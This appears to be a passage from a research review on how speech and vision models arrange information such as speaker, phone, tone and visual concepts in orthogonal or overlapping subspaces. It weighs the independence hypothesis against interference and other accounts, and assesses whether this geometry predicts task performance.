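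The image results are harder to interpret. Unlike a rotation, an invertible map can shrink unhelpful directions within a block, which changes the distances used to find nearest neighbours. The rise in the style ratio from 7.2 to 16.1 may therefore come from better scaling within the blocks, even if content and style are orthogonal. Deletion doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a block before setting it to zero makes no difference. Saha and colleagues propose deletion tests as the next step for image and language models.

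Geometric and functional measures also disagree in the motion and colour networks. An older method, which finds the single direction that best predicts each signal, gave motion and colour directions that were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.03. Each direction explained more than three quarters of the variation in its signal, so a probe could read the signal from it, yet deleting either direction changed task accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

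### Choosing a measure for the claim

For a claim about geometry, the choice of measure depends on whether variance matters. The smallest principal angle is enough to show that two subspaces have no direction in common. Showing that most of the phone variance lies outside the speaker directions requires CRV or a factorization score, together with a baseline and a statement of any rescaling of the data. The whole residual-variance curve is more useful than any single number from it because readers can look up the residual variance for the number of directions they intend to remove. Mohamed and colleagues suggest applying CRV to the frames of two speakers or two phones as well as to centroids.

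Testing a claim that one kind of information can be removed while another is kept requires new probes on held-out data and more than one score. For example, Naowarat and colleagues include the extreme case of a speaker subspace that spans all 768 dimensions of HuBERT's space. It gets the best possible retention and leakage scores because it contains everything, and the worst possible purity and interference scores because removing it leaves nothing.

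Orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for modular function. The motion and colour blocks pass the deletion test even though no rotation separates them, while the nearly perpendicular directions from the older method fail it. A comparable test in a speech model would delete the speaker block while the model runs and check that the model can still transcribe speech but can no longer identify the speaker. Deleting the phone block should disrupt transcription but leave speaker identification intact.

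## Why do the subspaces come out orthogonal, and does it matter for performance?

Along with their first measurements, Liu and colleagues proposed that the subspaces are orthogonal because speakers and phones vary independently in the processes that produce speech. A representation that is efficient and predicts speech well should therefore keep the two in orthogonal subspaces. The independence hypothesis extends this explanation to any factors that vary independently in the data.

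The reasoning is plausible. If knowing the speaker doesn't help predict the phone, encoding both along one direction only makes each harder to decode, whereas correlated factors can share a direction that encodes what they have in common. But near-orthogonality is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. A better test is whether the subspaces of dependent factors overlap more than those of independent ones.

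Factors can have orthogonal subspaces without being independent, which is a problem for the hypothesis. Neighbouring phones constrain each other, because every language allows only some sequences of sounds, yet Choi and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for the current and the previous phone. Their explanation is that separate directions prevent confusion between the two positions.

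### Tones and phones in three languages

Gubian and colleagues used lexical tones to test the hypothesis. Linguists usually treat tones as a separate layer of the syllable, largely independent of its phones, but languages differ in how much they restrict which tones can occur with which phones. For example, some linguists count two extra tones in Vietnamese that occur only in syllables ending in an obstruent, a consonant such as "p" or "t".

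They measured the dependence with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is based on how much one label reduces uncertainty about another, corrected for chance agreement. AMI is 0 for independent labels and 1 for complete dependence. They counted how often each tone occurs with each phone in the test recordings separately for the start of the syllable (onset), its vowel (nucleus) and its end (coda).

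| Language | Onset | Nucleus | Coda | Tone\Ph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.002 | highest |
| Vietnamese | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.134 | middle |
| Thai | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.179 | lowest |

For scale, two evenly split yes-or-no labels agree about 74% of the time when their AMI is 0.179 and about 53% of the time when it is 0.002. In all three positions, the dependence rises from Mandarin to Vietnamese to Thai, and Tone\Ph falls in the same order, as the hypothesis predicts.

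Three languages can be ranked in only six ways, so an unrelated property would match this ranking by chance one time in six. Finding the same ranking in several models and syllable positions adds little evidence, because the languages are always the same three. The number of phones in the test sets also falls in this order, from 51 to 46 to 38. Gubian and colleagues call the evidence "far from conclusive".

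The test language also affects the geometry more than the pretraining language does, which fits poorly with the hypothesis. If a network learns to separate factors because they are independent in its training data, the pretraining language should have the larger effect. Gubian and colleagues suggest that the geometry may depend more on the test language's sound patterns.

The averaging step in CRV could produce the same result without any difference in how the network arranges tones and phones. Suppose there are two tones and two phones, with effects of equal size at right angles. If each tone occurs equally often with both phones, Tone\Ph is 1. If the first tone instead occurs with the first phone 60% of the time, and the second tone with the second phone 60% of the time, the tone centroids move to (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2) and the phone centroids to (0.2, 1) and (−0.2, −1). Tone\Ph falls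 to 0.85, and with a 70% share it falls to 0.52. Because the centroids come from the test recordings, this effect would depend on the test language, regardless of what the model had learned.

Balanced averaging, described earlier for speakers and phones, would show how much of the ordering comes from this effect, but combinations that a language forbids have no frames to average.

Gubian and colleagues argue that tones must be roughly independent of a speaker's usual pitch, or listeners could not recognise a tone in an unfamiliar voice. Yet Tone\Spk is lower than Ph\Spk. The small number of tones may explain part of the gap, but tones and voices also both affect pitch. The simple form of the hypothesis does not account for the fact that two labels can be statistically independent and still share an acoustic cue.

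### Transformers trained on known factors

With artificial data, researchers can set the dependence between factors themselves. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols and the other two each emit one of four. The network receives each combination as a single token, one of 432, so nothing in the input indicates that there are five processes.

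To predict well, the network has to track what past tokens reveal about each process. A joint representation of all five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored representation, which tracks each process separately, needs two dimensions per process, or ten in total. It loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that each one's state can be updated separately once the token is known.

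Shai and colleagues isolated each factor's subspace by varying one factor at a time:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four processes and generate many sequences for the fifth.
2. Record the network's activations and subtract their mean, which removes the contribution of the fixed processes.
3. Repeat this for many choices of the fixed sequences and pool the results.
4. Run PCA on the pooled activations and keep the leading directions.

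Unlike class centroids, this procedure keeps interactions between factors. In the earlier entangled example, with frames (0.1s, 0.1p, s·p), varying either the speaker or the phone while holding the other fixed moves the frame mainly along the third axis. The procedure would therefore reveal the overlap that CRV misses.

The number of dimensions needed to hold 95% of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 before training to 11 after. That is close to the ten dimensions of the factored representation and far below the 135 that a joint one would need at the same threshold. The result was similar in networks with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint representation.

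Dimension counts alone do not show that the factors are orthogonal. Shai and colleagues found that the dimensions used by each factor separately added up to 14, while the combined data used 12, and they interpret near-equality as near-orthogonality. But even exact equality would show only that the subspaces share no direction. For example, two lines that cross at 45 degrees span two dimensions together, although they are not orthogonal.

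Their second test does measure angles, by averaging the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. This overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. It fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of factors when each factor was represented by its two leading directions. Two random planes in the network's 120-dimensional space would already have an overlap of only about 0.017, so the fall from the untrained value is more informative than a low final value.

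### What happens when the factors depend on each other

Shai and colleagues then linked the five processes in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the symbols emitted by those before it. The processes' states were now correlated but still conditionally independent, and the network again needed about ten dimensions. Dependence between factors therefore does not by itself prevent a factored representation, which is another reason to suspect that the averages contribute to the tone results.

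A third experiment broke conditional independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. A genuine token is informative about all five processes and a random one about none, but the network can't determine which kind it has received. This links the network's uncertainty about one process to its uncertainty about the others, so a factored representation loses some of the information needed for prediction.

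Even so, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% random tokens, they stayed close to that number. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions, which improved their predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring, even when it makes their predictions less accurate.

The bias is weaker in the recurrent networks that Shai and colleagues tested. A simple recurrent network with 32 units used about ten dimensions, but one with 64 units used about 16, and LSTMs spread their variance over more dimensions at smaller sizes. The LSTM result is relevant to speech because CPC-big and APC are built from LSTM layers. All of these networks learned from small artificial processes. Shai and colleagues think it is plausible that larger models trained on natural data behave the same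 way, but they have not shown this.

### Interference and limited space

Subspaces may also become orthogonal because factors that are active together interfere with each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained small networks on inputs with controlled correlations. The results were nearly the opposite of what the independence hypothesis predicts. Features that varied independently ended up at arbitrary angles, which differed between training runs, while features that always became active in pairs ended up orthogonal to their partners.

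The interference and independence accounts both predict orthogonal subspaces for speakers and phones, which are independent of each other and can interfere because every speech frame has both. The accounts differ for neighbouring phones, which are also present together in every frame but are not independent. Choi and colleagues found near-right angles between the subspaces for neighbouring phones, which fits the interference account but not the independence account.

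Correlated features can also end up closer together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when a network has too few dimensions for all its features, it may represent a feature mainly along directions it shares with correlated features. For example, words from medicine and astronomy can form sensible clusters even though the network reconstructs the individual words poorly. Whether correlated features share directions or are kept separate therefore depends partly on how many dimensions the network has available.

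*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can lie in almost the same direction and still be linearly readable. But if the vectors that represent and read the features must all have lengths near 1, different features must lie in approximately orthogonal directions. Anything in training that keeps vectors and weights from growing could therefore favour orthogonality, whether or not the features are independent.

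Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that the range of variables, rather than their independence, determines whether single neurons encode them separately. They study networks that minimise energy and whose activity can't be negative. Suppose two variables each range from −1 to 1. Encoding them in separate neurons requires adding 1 to each to avoid negative activity, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. If both variables can reach −1 together, a neuron that encodes their sum needs an offset of 2, which adds 2² = 4. If the lowest sum in the data is only −1.2, the offset adds 1.2² = 1.44, and the mixed neuron uses less energy.

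In this account, how much neurons' roles mix depends on whether the extreme combinations occur, not how often. Dorrell and colleagues found that removing those combinations mixed the roles much more than adding correlations that left the range intact. A language that forbids some tone-phone combinations might have a similar effect. But the theory concerns individual neurons, and Saha and colleagues showed that a network can separate functions into subspaces without separating them into different neurons.

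### Generalising to new combinations

Orthogonality may also follow from the need to recognise familiar things in new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider images that vary in several concepts, such as shape and colour. A fixed encoder turns each image into a vector, and a linear classifier for each concept learns from only some of the combinations. They set three requirements:

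- Every combination of concept values must be possible for the classifiers to output (divisibility).
- Classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations must be correct on all the others (transferability).
- Their predicted probabilities must not depend on which permitted set they were trained on (stability).

The paper proves that if these conditions hold, each vector is a sum of one part per concept, and the change in the vector when one concept switches value is orthogonal to the change when any other concept does. The proof assumes that every concept has two values and that the classifiers learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss, but not that the concepts are independent in the data. The permitted training sets are either all those with just over half the combinations of concept values, or small sets built around one combination by changing one concept at a time.

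The earlier example with two axes at 45 degrees shows why the angle matters. Each frame was s·(1, 0) + p·(0.71, 0.71), and some linear rule identified the phone without error. Suppose a classifier's training data lacks speaker −1 producing phone +1, and the classifier chooses the boundary with the widest margin, as gradient descent tends to do in the proof. That boundary is the line where the two coordinates add up to 1. The missing frame is (−0.29, 0.71), whose coordinates add up to 0.42, so the classifier wrongly labels it phone −1. If the axes were at right angles, the widest-margin boundary would be the speaker axis itself, and the classifier would label the missing frame correctly.

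Real models only partly fit this description. Uselis and colleagues tested three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, on datasets in which every combination of concepts is available. They estimated each concept value's part by averaging all images with that value, much as the speech studies compute centroids. Sums of these parts explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the directions that the classifiers use, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. (They first rescaled the data to keep a few dominant directions from inflating the figures.)

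The average cosine was about 0.53 to 0.55 between changes in the same concept and 0.09 to 0.12 between changes in different concepts. In an untrained model, the average between different concepts was 0.32, so training goes with greater orthogonality. The changes are still less orthogonal than random directions in 768 dimensions, which would average about 0.03, ignoring sign.

Models whose vectors were closer to a sum of separate parts also recognised concepts more accurately in unseen combinations, after training on 10% of the combinations. This correlation concerns additivity, not orthogonality, and the models also differed in size and training data. Uselis and colleagues note that their theory requires perfect stability and a fixed encoder, while real encoders learn from one dataset and need only work well on average.

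### Do better-separated layers recognise phones better?

Mohamed and colleagues tested whether geometry correlates with performance in speech models by comparing CRV and self-CRV with linear probe accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, with each layer of each model as one data point.

| Geometric measure | Probe | Within trained models | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ph\Spk | Phone | 0.54–0.78 in transformers, 1.0 in CPC-big | 0.54 |
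| Phone self-CRV | Phone | 0.69–0.90 | 0.94, including untrained models |
| Spk\Ph | Speaker | Not significant in any model | Weaker, but significant |
| Speaker self-CRV | Speaker | Significant only in wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec | Not significant in trained models |

Phone accuracy is more closely related to how evenly the phone centroids spread than to their orthogonality to speakers. An even spread can raise Ph\Spk, so the correlation between phone accuracy and Ph\Spk could partly be a side effect of that spread. The geometry predicts speaker accuracy poorly. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the models' implicit focus on speech recognition, but they leave the question open.

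In HuBERT and WavLM, layers whose individual frames were spread more evenly across dimensions, as measured by IsoScore, had higher phone accuracy but lower speaker accuracy. The other trained models showed no significant relationship between IsoScore and accuracy.

The significance tests treat layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers resemble each other because each transformer layer adds to the output of the layer below. If each measure has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring layers, 12 layers are equivalent to fewer than three independent observations under a common approximation. The p-values would then be much too small.

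Depth may also raise both Ph\Spk and phone accuracy. Deeper layers take in more context, which can help a probe identify the phone, and Ph\Spk rises with depth even in untrained HuBERT. If both measures rise at every layer, their rank correlation is 1, even if they rise for unrelated reasons. The perfect correlation in CPC-big is therefore weaker evidence of a direct link between them than it seems.

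Pooling trained and untrained models may also have inflated the correlation of 0.94. Trained models have both higher phone accuracy and higher phone self-CRV than untrained ones, so the gap between the two groups alone would produce a positive correlation. That gap can't explain the correlations of 0.69 to 0.90 within single trained models.

Comparing the same layer across many models, or following one layer through training, would hold depth constant. An experiment that changes the geometry would give stronger evidence, because it could show whether separation itself improves performance.

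### Forcing the subspaces apart

Cox and Barker (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*. They averaged the last-layer frames that wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM produced for each utterance, then trained a small network to convert the average into a vector of 768 numbers, half meant to encode content and half the speaker. They left the speech model unchanged.

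For training, a speech synthesiser produced the same 256 sentences in each of 32 voices, so speaker and content are exactly independent. The training loss pulls together the speaker halves of utterances with the same voice and the content halves of utterances with the same sentence, and pushes other utterances apart.

A further term, the orthogonality loss, multiplies each number in one half by each number in the other, sums each product over a batch of utterances, and penalises the squares of these sums. This discourages the values in the two halves from varying together, so it is closer to a test of leakage than to a test of the angle between the subspaces. The halves are already orthogonal as subspaces because they use different coordinates.

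Cox and Barker compared this full model with the original averaged vectors and with models trained on only speaker or only content. The speaker task is to decide whether two recordings have the same voice. It is scored by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50%. The content task is to recognise spoken keywords. All figures are percentages, and the rows labelled "Separate" combine the two single-subspace models.

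| Speech model | Training | Speaker error, speaker half | Keyword accuracy, content half | Speaker error, content half | Keyword accuracy, speaker half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 45.5 | 81.2 | – | – |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Separate | 37.3 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 34.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Full | 36.8 | 46.8 | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| HuBERT | None | 36.4 | 95.7 | – | – |
| HuBERT | Separate | 26.9 | 90.7 | 43.7 | 83.2 |
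| HuBERT | Full | 27.2 | 89.7 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| WavLM | None | 38.7 | 96.9 | – | – |
| WavLM | Separate | 24.6 | 93.8 | 44.2 | 81.5 |
| WavLM | Full | 24.7 | 93.0 | 42.5 | 84.9 |

The full model recognises speakers much better than the original vectors do, but the speaker-only model comes within about half a percentage point of the full model. The improvement therefore comes from training on speaker labels, not from also learning a separate content subspace. Keyword accuracy falls in every case, most for wav2vec 2.0. Cox and Barker suggest that training on whole sentences discards information about single words.

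The last two columns measure leakage, so good separation would give a high speaker error and a low keyword accuracy. The full model does worse on both measures than the single-subspace models for all three speech models. With HuBERT, the full model's speaker half still gives 85.1% keyword accuracy, close to the 89.7% from its content half. One possible reason is that both halves come from the same hidden layer, which has to carry both kinds of information.

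None of the controls learns both subspaces together without the orthogonality loss, which penalizes their overlap, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that loss. Learning them together with the loss gave no clear advantage on either task over learning each one alone.
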